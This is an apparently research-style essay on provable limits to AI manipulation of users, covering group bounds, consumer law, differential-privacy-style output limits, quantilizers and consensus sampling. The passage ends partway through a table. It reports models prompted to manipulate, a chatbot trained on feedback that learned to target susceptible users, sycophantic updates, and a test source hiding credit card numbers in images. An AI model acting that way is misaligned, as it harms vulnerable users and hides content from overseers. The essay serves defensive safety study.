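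The auditor could instead rank the groups and average over the worst of them. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* compares each group's rate of a yes-or-no outcome with the overall average. Any reliable test for the largest gap needs a sample that grows in proportion to the number of groups, while a test based on the tail average of the gaps needs one that grows at most with the square root of that number. Going from ten yes-or-no traits to twenty multiplies the number of groups by 1,024 but the sample for the tail-average test by at most about 32. If the auditor can recruit people from any group she chooses, the sample needed for the tail-average test doesn't depend on the number of groups.

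This test can miss one badly affected group because averaging dilutes the effect. With 1,024 equal groups and a tail of 5%, a gap of 100 percentage points in one group and no gap elsewhere gives a tail average of about 2 points. The test also measures only differences, so it would detect nothing if the assistant shifted everyone by the same large amount.

There may also be no saving, because the sample size in the paper's formula grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap to be detected. For a gap of 5 percentage points and a tail of 5% of the groups, the formula, ignoring its unknown constants, gives a smaller sample than a test for the largest gap only beyond about 64 million groups, or roughly 26 yes-or-no traits. The formula is only an upper limit on the sample needed, so the test may do better in practice, but an ordinary study shouldn't rely on that.

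PAC-Bayesian bounds solve a different problem, which is that a developer may want to train a model and certify it on the same data. Atbir and colleagues derive one for tail averages over groups. For n groups of m people each, an effect measured from 0 to 100 and an error probability δ, the margin is at least

100 × √(ln(2n√m/δ) / (2αm))

where α is now the fraction of groups in the tail. Training adds a further term that grows as the model moves away from a version fixed in advance. With 20 groups of 50 people, α = 1/20 (so that only the worst group counts) and δ = 5%, the margin is 131 points, which is vacuous on a 100-point scale. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 48,000 people per group.

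The bound is so loose partly because it holds for any distribution of losses and any choice of model. Its advantage over the C/√n adjustment in group DRO is that it is proven, while C is a guess that the developer tunes. In their experiments, Atbir and colleagues treated the classes in a dataset as groups and got useful bounds when α was fairly large. The value of α that gave the tightest bound did not give the best classifier.

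Finally, an auditor could bound the tail average within each listed group instead of the mean. Dentcheva and Tian take a similar approach to classifiers, scoring each group with one risk measure and combining the scores with a second. A bound on the tail average would protect the most susceptible members of each listed group, but the auditor would need to know individual effects, and avoiding that need is the reason for working with group means.

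### Who decides which groups count

A developer who chooses the list of groups can leave out those that would fail. Consumer protection law provides some independent starting points for the list, because applying it has long required deciding whose reaction to a sales practice matters.

Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts and authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The directive's recitals leave them to decide how that consumer would typically react using their own judgment rather than a statistical test, so a measured mean of 2 points would be evidence but could not settle a case.

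The benchmark becomes the average member of a clearly identifiable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour, the group is particularly vulnerable to it because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The European Commission's 2021 guidance treats the listed traits as examples, so other vulnerabilities can count. This rule is the closest legal analogue of a worst-group bound. It has a similar gap, because the court considers the effect on the group's average member even if someone in the group is far more suggestible than the rest. Credulity, unlike the other listed traits, is susceptibility itself, which an auditor would most like to know, but no company has a record of it.

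Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission considers whether a practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. When a seller targets a particular audience, the Commission considers the effect on an ordinary member of that audience, so an advertisement for a cure aimed at terminally ill people has to meet a stricter standard than one for a prescription drug aimed at doctors. The statement also sets a limit by quoting an older decision, in which the Commission said that selling "Danish pastry" is not deceptive just because a few people may believe it all comes from Denmark.

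The American test defines the group by the audience the seller chose, which suits advertising better than chatbots. A general assistant has no particular audience, but training may lead it to treat some users differently without anyone intending it. The 1983 statement predates that problem, and a developer would be taking a risk by assuming that it doesn't cover unintended targeting.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act goes further in some ways. It bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect, so the developer need not have intended it. The ban protects individuals as well as groups, so a low group mean is no defence if the system has exploited one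 member of the group and caused them significant harm.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a social or economic situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. Exploiting loneliness may still violate the same article's separate ban on manipulative techniques. A developer who copied the three legal categories would therefore leave out lonely people, an obvious group to test for a companionship app.

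Persuasion experiments cannot directly measure whether a system meets the legal standard of significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues studied milder outcomes because inflicting real harm on participants would be unethical. A limit on shifts in belief can supply evidence about compliance with Article 5, but it does not measure significant harm. For a voluntary guarantee, the legal categories are a sensible minimum, and an outside auditor should add groups suited to the product and settle the list before the trial begins.

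### What the DeepMind studies show about groups

Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments large enough to show how much results can vary between settings. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the time. About a third of participants read the one-sided information cards. Another third talked to a version of the model with a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, and the rest talked to a version that was also told to use manipulative tactics. The following shares of participants who initially disagreed with the promoted side crossed the midpoint of the scale to join it.

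| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

An average over the three topics would hide the large effect in finance. The results for health are harder to interpret because the cards there, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, and because participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other topics. A worst-group bound for a general assistant should list combinations of users and topics, since a group that resists advice about supplements may follow advice about investments.

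The studies had 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. For each of the three topics, the researchers compared the countries on two measures of belief change and two of willingness to act. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. British and American participants did not differ significantly in 7 of 12 comparisons according to the table of results, or 9 of 14 according to the text. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, including one that cost money, even though fewer of them strengthened their existing belief.

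These comparisons pool the people who talked to the model with those who read the cards, so they show that outcomes differed between countries but not that the model's influence differed. Indian participants might have been more willing to sign a petition whoever asked them. The materials also differed, since Indian participants considered topics such as farm subsidies and chose between Indian investment funds.

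The researchers could use the same data to answer the question about influence, because they randomized participants in every country. The smallest combination of country and topic, health in India, had 838 people, or about 280 per condition. If changes in belief had a standard deviation of 22 points there too, comparing one version of the model with the cards would give margins of about 4 to 5 points for all nine combinations, after correcting for nine tests. Bounding the effect on vulnerable users would require recruiting similar numbers from each vulnerable group, and Akbulut and colleagues leave research on the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work.

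## Limiting influence relative to a baseline

Tail bounds and worst-group bounds require measuring how much people change. A *relative limit* instead restricts how far the assistant may depart from a baseline, and one version covers every user without measuring anyone.

The idea comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a population without revealing much about any one person. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a count of 52-year-old women that would be 523 with Jessie's record and 522 without it. The agency adds random noise, so either number could be published in either case. The procedure is ε-differentially private if no set of outputs is more than e^ε times as likely with one person's record as with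 a different record in its place. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the published number is weak evidence about Jessie.

This suggests two limits on manipulation. An *odds limit* caps how much a user's own odds change, and an *output limit* caps how much more likely the assistant is than the baseline to produce a given output.

### The odds limit

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A user who goes from 50% to 80% sure has moved from odds of 1 to odds of 4. One who goes from 98% to 99.5% has moved from 49 to 199, which is also about fourfold. The logarithm of the odds rises by about 1.4 in both cases, although the first user moved 30 percentage points and the second moved 1.5. Under the rules of probability, a given piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, wherever they started. An odds limit therefore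 caps how strong the conversation can be as evidence for the user.

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, give formulas for converting such a limit into probabilities. Someone who starts with probability p can end no higher than

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε))

The largest possible rise is (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). At ε = 1.4 that is 34 percentage points, from 33% to 67%.

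To check a limit on odds, an auditor has to either measure people's beliefs or model them. Measured odds are very sensitive to small changes near the ends of the scale, where moving a slider from 98% to 99% about doubles the odds and moving it to 100% makes them infinite. If the limit compares the user with a baseline, the auditor also has to know what that same user would have believed under the baseline, which no experiment can show. A model of the user can supply that belief, but the guarantee then depends on the model's accuracy.

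### The output limit

An output limit applies to the assistant's replies. For every input and every set S of possible outputs,

P(assistant's output is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(baseline's output is in S)

The input is everything the system can use when it replies, including the conversation so far and any stored profile of the user. Suppose someone asks whether to stop taking an antidepressant, and the baseline model advises stopping at once in 1% of its replies to that input. With a factor of 2, the assistant may give that advice in at most 2% of its replies. The assistant may never give the advice if the baseline never does.

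This also limits what users do. Take any user, and let q(y) be the probability that they stop the drug after reading reply y. Then

P(stops, with assistant) = Σ P_assistant(y) × q(y) ≤ Σ e^ε × P_baseline(y) × q(y) = e^ε × P(stops, with baseline)

The inequality holds for each reply separately, so it holds for the sum. The proof doesn't require knowing q, because the same q appears on both sides. It works even for a very suggestible user, for whom q may be 1 for replies that everyone else ignores. So every response by every user is at most e^ε times as likely with the assistant as with the baseline.

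Nothing anyone does with an output after it is produced can loosen the limit, and that includes a user's reaction to it. Privacy researchers call this property *post-processing*. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, prove a version for any cause and any outcome, and point out that the ratio is what medical researchers call relative risk.

Their version also states the assumption that the choice of system affects the user only through the output. If advertising makes people trust the new assistant more than the old one, the same words may have a different effect, and q is no longer the same on both sides. Influence can also have more than one route. In an example from Tschantz and colleagues, a woman's genetic status affects a survey through both her own answer and her son's, so its effect can be twice as large on the log scale as through one answer.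 Similarly, if a user and their spouse each have a conversation with the assistant, the limit on the two conversations together is 2ε. Repeated conversations with one user loosen the limit in the same way.

The proof works for beliefs too, if we average over the replies the system might give. A user whose average belief would be m under the baseline can have an average of at most e^ε × m with the assistant, and never more than 100. The largest possible shift is therefore

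100 × (1 − e^(−ε))

A factor of 2 limits the shift to 50 points, and a factor of 1.1 limits it to about 9. Any factor below 10 rules out the 90-point shifts in the example population, and any factor below about 1.67 also rules out the 40-point shifts.

An output limit is therefore a worst-case guarantee, and a proof about the two systems can establish it without a theory of how people react. However, the assistant has to stay close to the baseline. Capping every user's shift at 5 points requires a factor of 1.053, which leaves the assistant little room to be better than the baseline at anything.

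### Allowing rare exceptions

Under a strict output limit, the assistant may never say anything that the baseline has no chance of saying. The (ε, δ) version relaxes this by adding a small allowance δ:

P(assistant's output is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(baseline's output is in S) + δ

To see what this means for users, let S be all the replies whose probability exceeds e^ε times the baseline's. Their total excess is at most δ. Since q(y) is never more than 1, multiplying each reply's excess by q(y) can't increase the total, so

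P(harm, with assistant) ≤ e^ε × P(harm, with baseline) + δ

With δ = 0.01%, a hundred million users having one conversation each could suffer up to 10,000 additional harms. But the limit applies to each input separately, so the assistant can't concentrate those harms on the most susceptible users. The hundred susceptible users in the example population could suffer at most 0.01 additional harms in expectation. If δ limited only the average over the million users, all hundred could be harmed.

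It is tempting to read δ as the chance that the strict limit fails. Kazan and colleagues warn against this, because a limit that holds for each output with probability 1 − δ does not survive post-processing. Suppose the two systems give three kinds of reply to the question about antidepressants:

| Reply | Baseline | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A: a frightening false story about the drug | 0% | 1% |
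| B: advice to stop at once | 5% | 10% |
| Anything else | 95% | 89% |

With probability 99%, the assistant gives a reply that is at most twice as likely as under the baseline. But a user who stops the drug after either A or B does so 11% of the time with the assistant and 5% with the baseline. That is 2.2 times as often, and the response is far more common than the 1% of replies that exceed the twofold limit. The (ε, δ) limit correctly allows for this, since 2 × 5% + 1% = 11%. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, found the same flaw in a related privacy measure and proposed a stricter version that also covers anything people later derive from the outputs.

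A cap on the difference in probabilities can still allow serious harm if the factor is dropped. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows this for privacy. A procedure that picks one of n participants at random and publishes their full record satisfies such a cap at 1/n, although it always exposes somebody. Likewise, an assistant that badly manipulated one user in a thousand, chosen at random, would satisfy a cap of 0.1%. So δ has to be tiny compared with one divided by the number of conversations. For a hundred million conversations, it must be below 10⁻⁸ to keep the expected number of exceptions below one.

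### Why before-and-after limits forbid teaching

An odds limit could compare the user's belief after a conversation with their belief before it. Privacy researchers tried an equivalent limit and had to abandon it. In an example from Kasiviswanathan and Smith, an insurer that knows nothing about smoking reads a study linking it to lung disease and raises the premium of a smoker called Alice. The insurer's beliefs about Alice change greatly even if she never took part in the study.

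No way of publishing the study avoids this. If a publication is informative at all, some result is more likely in one possible state of the world than in another. A reader could be unsure which of those two states is the real one, and have an opinion of Alice that depends on the answer. Seeing the result will change that reader's opinion of her. A tight limit on the change from prior to posterior belief, for every possible prior, therefore rules out every publication that tells people much.

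Differential privacy avoids this problem because it compares the insurer's posterior after the actual study with the posterior it would have had if the study had used a default value in place of Alice's data. The link between smoking and disease appears in both, so it cancels out. Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that under ε-differential privacy, the two posterior probabilities of any claim differ by at most e^ε − 1, whatever the insurer believed beforehand. At ε = 0.1, that is about 10.5 percentage points.

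An assistant that corrects errors is in the same position as the study. Suppose a user is 70% sure that vaccines cause autism, and a good explanation brings this down to 10%, changing their odds by a factor of 21. A before-and-after limit of 2 would require the assistant to leave them at least 54% sure of the false claim. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that rewarding models for keeping views unchanged could lead them to discourage people who want to reconsider. But if the assistant is instead compared with a reliable encyclopedia that would also have brought the user down to 10%, its effect on them is zero.

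In the privacy case, the baseline comes from removing Alice's record, which leaves the rest of the study intact, so both versions automatically contain the general knowledge. There is no comparable way to produce a baseline for an assistant, so somebody has to find one that includes the teaching and leaves out the manipulation. A correct new fact counts as influence if the baseline is out of date, and flattery from the assistant counts as none if the baseline flatters people by the same amount.

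### Persuasion under a privacy limit

*Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which a privacy limit also restrains a persuader. In the model, a sender commits to a rule for what to disclose, and a receiver who knows the rule updates their beliefs rationally. For example, an auctioneer knows whether a web user belongs to an advertiser's target group. The advertiser thinks there is a 47.5% chance that the user does, and will buy the advertising space if that probability reaches 50%.

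With no privacy limit, the auctioneer can recommend buying whenever the user is a target and in about 90% of the cases when the user isn't. Given a recommendation, the probability that the user is a target is then exactly 50%, and the advertiser buys 95% of the time, even though the auctioneer follows the announced rule throughout.

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, the advertiser's probability has to stay between 45% and just under 50%, so the advertiser never buys. With ε = 0.095 and δ = 0.01, the advertiser buys 54% of the time. This is an extreme case, because Pan and colleagues chose the starting probability so that the threshold would be barely out of reach, but it shows how much a persuader can gain from a 1% allowance (δ).

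The limit protects the web user, whose data the auctioneer holds. It restrains persuasion of the advertiser only because the advertiser cares about the same fact that the limit protects. If the advertiser were buying access to 100 people, the limit would apply to each person's data separately. At ε = 0.1, the advertiser's odds that all 100 are targets rather than none could then change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The model's receivers also understand the sender's rule and reason perfectly, so they poorly represent users who are easy to manipulate. An output limit on an assistant doesn't require assuming that users understand the assistant's rule or reason perfectly.

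### Weak protection for people already at risk

The highest risk of harm that a factor of 2 permits varies widely between users, as the following table shows. The last column is for a two-way limit, which caps the ratio in both directions, as differential privacy does, so avoiding harm must also stay at least half as likely as under the baseline.

| Risk under the baseline | Highest risk, one-way limit | Highest risk, two-way limit |
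|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 100% (vacuous) | 75% |
| 60% | 100% (vacuous) | 80% |

The limit permits one additional harm among a thousand people with a risk of 0.1%, but 300 among a thousand people with a risk of 30%. The people already at risk, whom a manipulation guarantee most needs to cover, therefore get the weakest protection in absolute terms.

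Critics of differential privacy quoted by Kazan and colleagues similarly complain that people care more about a small increase in a risk that is already high than about a large relative increase in a tiny one. Kazan and colleagues respond that a relative limit also implies an absolute one. With a factor of 2, the most any probability can rise is 17 percentage points under an odds limit, 33 under a two-way output limit and 50 under a one-way limit. This response works only for small factors, because a limit that permits a rise of 33 points offers little protection to someone in crisis.

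A better remedy is to vary the factor. An output limit applies to each input separately, so a developer could allow a factor of 2 for questions about cooking and 1.1 for conversations with signs of a crisis, where a risk of 30% could then rise only to 33%. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) takes a similar approach to privacy, letting the permitted increase in an adversary's odds ratio depend on its prior value. For an assistant, this helps only users whose messages reveal that they are at risk, so a lonely person who asks about cooking would still get the looser limit.

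The limit also applies to good outcomes. If 10% of smokers would quit after talking to the baseline, a factor of 2 prevents the assistant from getting more than 20% to quit. A developer might try to avoid this by limiting only replies labelled harmful. But the post-processing proof adds up all replies, so harm could then increase through unlabelled replies.

### Choosing the baseline

An output limit needs a baseline that produces the same kind of outputs, such as an older model. Having no assistant is a natural baseline for measuring effects, but it doesn't work for an output limit. There would be no replies under that baseline, so every reply from the assistant would be infinitely more likely by comparison.

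The baseline also has to be acceptable in absolute terms. An assistant that stayed within a factor of 1.1 of OpenAI's withdrawn sycophantic update from April 2025 would meet a strict limit but be about as sycophantic as that update. Updating the baseline is also risky, because the permitted changes multiply. If each new release may depart from the previous one by a factor of 2, the fifth may be 32 times as likely as the original to say something harmful. A developer should therefore keep a fixed reference model and replace it only after someone has evaluated the replacement independently of the old one, though a fixed model's knowledge goes out of date.

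*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a deliberative poll as the baseline. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens read balanced briefing material, discuss policy proposals in small groups and question competing experts. Organizers survey them before and after. Under this proposal, an assistant should influence a user roughly as the poll would have. People may agree that this is a fair way to change opinions even if they disagree about which way opinions should change.

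The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, covering 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans gave their views on one of 12 topics before and after talking to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models were not told to persuade anyone.

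Ignoring direction, individual views moved by an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale for the general policy questions and 1.30 points for the questions about chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll. The two shifts were positively related for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01), but not significantly related among people who had talked about travel. The six models did not differ significantly in their influence, although participants found some much more compelling than others.

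The resemblance to deliberation was limited. In the polls on general policy, the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans moved 0.31 points closer together, while the gap was essentially unchanged after the conversations with a model. The spread of individual opinions shrank in the polls and grew slightly after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but did not test this.

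The relationship also held within groups defined by party and by initial attitude. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, results for the general policy questions could be broken down only by party, because the original polls' results for other groups are unpublished. Even complete results for large groups would provide little information about a badly affected minority.

A correlation also doesn't limit the size of an effect. If a model moved every average ten times as far in the same direction, the correlation would be the same. The benchmark is therefore a useful check on direction only, because a model that moved people the opposite way from deliberation would deserve investigation. Kroner Dale and colleagues say that the benchmark is not meant as a training target, and that a model could move people the right way with bad arguments. A deliberative poll also can't be the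 baseline for an output limit, because it produces opinions but no replies to compare with the assistant's.

### Combining a relative limit with a tail bound

A relative limit says little about people whose baseline risk is high, and a tail bound says little about very small groups. They work better together. Let b be a user's probability of harm under the baseline and h the same user's probability with the assistant, so that h ≤ e^ε × b for everyone. Take the fraction α of users with the highest h. Their average h is at most e^ε times their own average b. Their average b is in turn no higher than the tail average of b, because no group of that size has a higher one. Therefore

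tail average of h ≤ e^ε × tail average of b

The (ε, δ) version adds δ to the right-hand side. For each user, the increase in risk, h − b, is at most (e^ε − 1) × b, so the same argument gives

tail average of the increase ≤ (e^ε − 1) × tail average of b

Suppose the three groups in the example population have baseline risks of 0.1%, 5% and 30%. The 2% tail average of baseline risk is 5.1%. If the assistant can at most double each person's risk, the tail average rises by at most 5.1 percentage points, to 10.3%. The risk for each of the hundred people at highest risk also cannot exceed 60%, whereas a tail bound alone would allow it to reach 100%.

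A developer won't know each user's baseline risk b, but can bound its tail average using the overall average. Since no risk is negative, the tail average of b is at most the overall average divided by α. The overall average can come from an ordinary trial of the baseline, or from years of experience with an older model. Here the overall average is 0.2%, so the 2% tail average is at most 10%. With a factor of 1.1, the increase is at most a tenth of b, so its tail average is at most 1 percentage point.

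An ordinary trial of the assistant can't establish that on its own. If it found an average risk of 0.2% in both groups, the tail average of the increase could still be as high as 10 points. The relative limit lowers that bound to 1 point, without anybody having to observe an individual effect. For tails of 0.2% or smaller, dividing the average by the tail's size, α, gives a bound of 100% or more, which rules nothing out. But a factor of 1.1 alone still prevents any user's risk from rising by more than about 9 points.

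## Building systems that keep a relative limit, and how the limit grows over a conversation

An output limit covers every reply an assistant could give, so a developer can't show that it holds by sampling replies. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) point out in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* that tests can expose a violation of such a limit but can't show that there are none. The developer has to design the assistant so that the limit always holds. Researchers have published at least three ways to do this, none aimed mainly at manipulation.

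### Choosing among a baseline's better replies

A *quantilizer* picks at random from a baseline's better replies instead of searching for the single best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed it in 2015. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the concern was that a system might maximize a score that leaves out something its operators care about. For example, a trading program might make money without regard for whether it causes a market crash.

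The method takes a baseline model, a score such as predicted user approval, and a fraction q. With q = 10%, the developer could draw 100 replies from the baseline, rank them by score, and send one of the top 10 at random.

Suppose the baseline gives a harmful reply with probability p. The 100 draws then include 100p harmful replies on average, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching the user. So the chance that the user receives a harmful reply is at most 10p, or p/q in general. This is an output limit with e^ε = 1/q, and it holds even if the score ranks every harmful reply at the top. Drawing n replies and sending the best one is the special case q = 1/n. When Sharma and colleagues picked the best of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering ones could have risen at most 32-fold, but it changed little.

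Taylor proved that no other way of choosing replies gets a higher average score without exceeding the same factor. A larger factor always weakens the guarantee, because all of the baseline's hidden harm might come from the reply whose probability has risen most. If the baseline gives the top-scoring reply one time in a million, an assistant that always gives it could be a million times as harmful.

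Like any tight output limit, this one prevents the assistant from being much better than the baseline. To cap the shift in any user's average belief at 5 points, q has to be 95%, so the developer may discard only the lowest-scoring 5% of replies.

The bound on expected harm also fails if benefits offset harms in the baseline's average. Suppose a tenth of the baseline's replies shift a user by 10 points in the harmful direction and another tenth by 10 points in the beneficial direction, for an average of zero. If the harmful replies score highest, a quantilizer with q = 10% shifts the user by 10 points in the harmful direction every time, although the bound is ten times the baseline's average, which is zero. The developer should therefore count beneficial effects as zero, as with the tail average.

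### Staying close to a model that never saw the data

In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) propose a definition meant to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. In the strict version, a model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt and every such work, it is at most 2^k times as likely to produce any given output as a safe model that had no access to the work. This is an output limit with a separate baseline for each work.

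Their simplest construction has three steps:

1. Split the training data into halves, with each copyrighted work in only one of them.
2. Train a model on each half.
3. Give every output a probability proportional to the smaller of its probabilities under the two models.

A text that one model has memorized is very unlikely under the other, so the smaller of its two probabilities is tiny. The smaller probabilities add up to less than 1, and their sum Z measures how much the models overlap. Rescaling them to add up to 1 multiplies each by 1/Z, so the combined model makes no output more than 1/Z times as likely as either model does. In one of the paper's examples, each model outputs its own memorized text half the time, and the two otherwise give the same probabilities. Z is then one half, and the combined model never outputs either text.

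Sampling from this combined distribution may be impractical for large networks, so Vyas and colleagues also offer a filter. The developer samples a reply from any model and accepts it only if its probability under that model is at most a chosen multiple of its probability under every safe model. Otherwise the developer draws again. The overall factor is at most the multiple divided by the acceptance rate, so a multiple of 1.5 with 75% acceptance gives a factor of at most 2. The filter requires repeated sampling and computing each candidate's probability under every model.

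Splitting the data would not work well against manipulation. A developer can confine a novel to one half, but if 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, both halves will contain such users and both models may learn to encourage them. A better baseline would be the model before any training on user feedback, combined with the filter.

The filter works poorly on long replies. If the new model makes each word of a 200-word reply only 5% more likely than the baseline does, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times as likely (1.05^200). A filter with a multiple of 1.5 would reject it, and probably nearly everything else the new model wrote at that length.

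The prompt also affects what a relative limit allows. Vyas and colleagues note that if a user pastes in a text and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too, so the definition allows this. That is reasonable for copyright, but less reassuring when a user describes a delusion and asks for confirmation, because the safe model may also confirm it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee covers a single prompt that doesn't depend on the training data, but not a series of prompts such as a conversation.

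### Sampling where several models agree

Both of these methods need a baseline that somebody trusts. The method that Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* needs only a group of models, some of them safe, and nobody has to know which. The developer chooses the number s of models to assume safe and a maximum number of rounds R. Each round works as follows:

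1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a reply from it.
2. Compute the reply's probability under every model.
3. Accept the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of those numbers divided by the average of them all.

If no reply passes within R rounds, the system abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe. The unsafe one gives a particular flattering reply 60% of the time, and the safe ones each give it 0.1% of the time. The two lowest probabilities average 0.1% and all three average about 20%. Dividing the first average by the second shows that the reply passes about one time in 200. A reply that all three models give equally often always passes.

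The theorem follows from multiplying the chance of drawing a reply in a given round by the chance of accepting it. The chance of drawing it is its average probability under all the models, and the product is the average of its s lowest probabilities. This can't exceed its average probability under the safe models, whichever those are. Over R rounds, the probability of any kind of harm is therefore at most R times its average probability under the s safest models, or 0.1% × R here.

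How often the system abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing a rate below 10% takes 22 rounds, which allows the system's risk to reach 22 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and they expect the method to suit short, constrained answers better than long free-form ones.

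They tested consensus sampling on images from three sources. Two were the image generator Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used the same generator to hide a fictitious credit card number in each picture. The pictures looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150. Choosing a source at random would have released such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none for 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. However, no failures in 30 prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%. The two safe sources also overlapped as much as possible, because they were the same model.

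In a second test, one of three sources hid a message of 1 to 16 bits in random 64-bit strings. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much better than short ones. A one-bit message appears by chance in half of all strings, so the safe sources produce it too. Manipulation is often more like the one-bit message, because ordinary models already manipulate users fairly often. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a study in which models agreed with a user's wrong opinion between 46.6% and 95.1% of the time, depending on the model family. If even the safest models agree with wrong opinions that often, consensus sampling from them will too. The method suits manipulative habits that only one developer's training has produced.

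*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. When every round has failed, it collects the rejected replies that came closest to acceptance and sends one of them. In simulations based on Qwen models, the "safe rate" rose from 20% to 83%. It rose from 1% to 68% when the unsafe models colluded. But this rate is the share of all attempts that end with a reply from a safe model, so every abstention counts against the original method. Subtracting the abstentions gives a different picture:

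| Method | Reply from a safe model | No reply | Reply from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Never abstains | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Original, with collusion | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Never abstains, with collusion | 68% | 0% | 32% |

The new version is far more useful, but it sends about twice as many replies from unsafe models. Its safety proof assumes the fallback is so rare that its risk is negligible, but in these simulations the original method ran out of rounds 72% of the time. Abstaining is better for a guarantee against harm, perhaps with a plain message that refers the user elsewhere.

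### Why a penalty on average divergence is weaker

Developers already discourage models from drifting too far during training, usually by penalizing the *KL divergence* from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the assistant's own replies, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

Because it is an average, a few enormous ratios can hide among many ordinary ones. Suppose a harmful reply has probability b under the baseline and a under the assistant, and the two systems otherwise behave alike. The divergence is

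a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With b = 0.1%, this reaches 1 nat only when a is about 22%. If the developer instead capped every ratio at e (an output limit with ε = 1), the probability of the harmful reply could rise to only 0.27%.

| Probability under the baseline | Highest with an average divergence of 1 nat | Highest with every ratio capped at e |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 2.7% |
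| 0.1% | 22% | 0.27% |
| 0.01% | 16% | 0.027% |
| 0.0001% | 9.5% | 0.00027% |

The average barely distinguishes a rare harm from a very rare one. A one-in-a-million reply can become a one-in-ten reply at the same price.

Vyas and colleagues prove a bound for KL divergence, but they have to assume that the logarithm of the ratio is almost always close to its average. The example breaks that assumption because the logarithm is about 5.4 for the 22% of replies that are harmful and slightly below zero for the rest.

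Training usually averages the penalty over prompts as well, so large effects on a small minority of users can again be hidden. Always giving a user a reply that the baseline gives 0.1% of the time produces a divergence of ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats. If the assistant does this to the hundred most susceptible people in the example population and treats everyone else exactly as the baseline would, the average over the million users is 0.0007 nats. If it targeted 2% of users, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do, the average would be 0.14 nats. A developer who measured such a small average would probably find it reassuring.

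A penalty doesn't cap a model's divergence, because the model can exceed any level if the extra reward is large enough. KL penalties therefore can't support a guarantee to each user. They are still worth using, since they keep a model fluent and discourage wholesale changes in behavior.

### How limits multiply over a conversation

Suppose each reply satisfies an output limit of ε, given everything said so far. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages. When we divide its probability with the assistant by its probability with the baseline, the user's own messages cancel, because the same user reacts in the same way to the same history. What remains is one ratio per reply, each at most e^ε. After T replies,

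P(conversation, with assistant) ≤ e^(Tε) × P(conversation, with baseline)

Privacy researchers call this *composition*. With ε = 0.1, each reply may be about 1.1 times as likely as under the baseline, which sounds strict. The limits grow quickly:

| Replies | Factor | Highest risk, if 0.1% with the baseline | Largest shift in average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 10 points |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.20% | 50 points |
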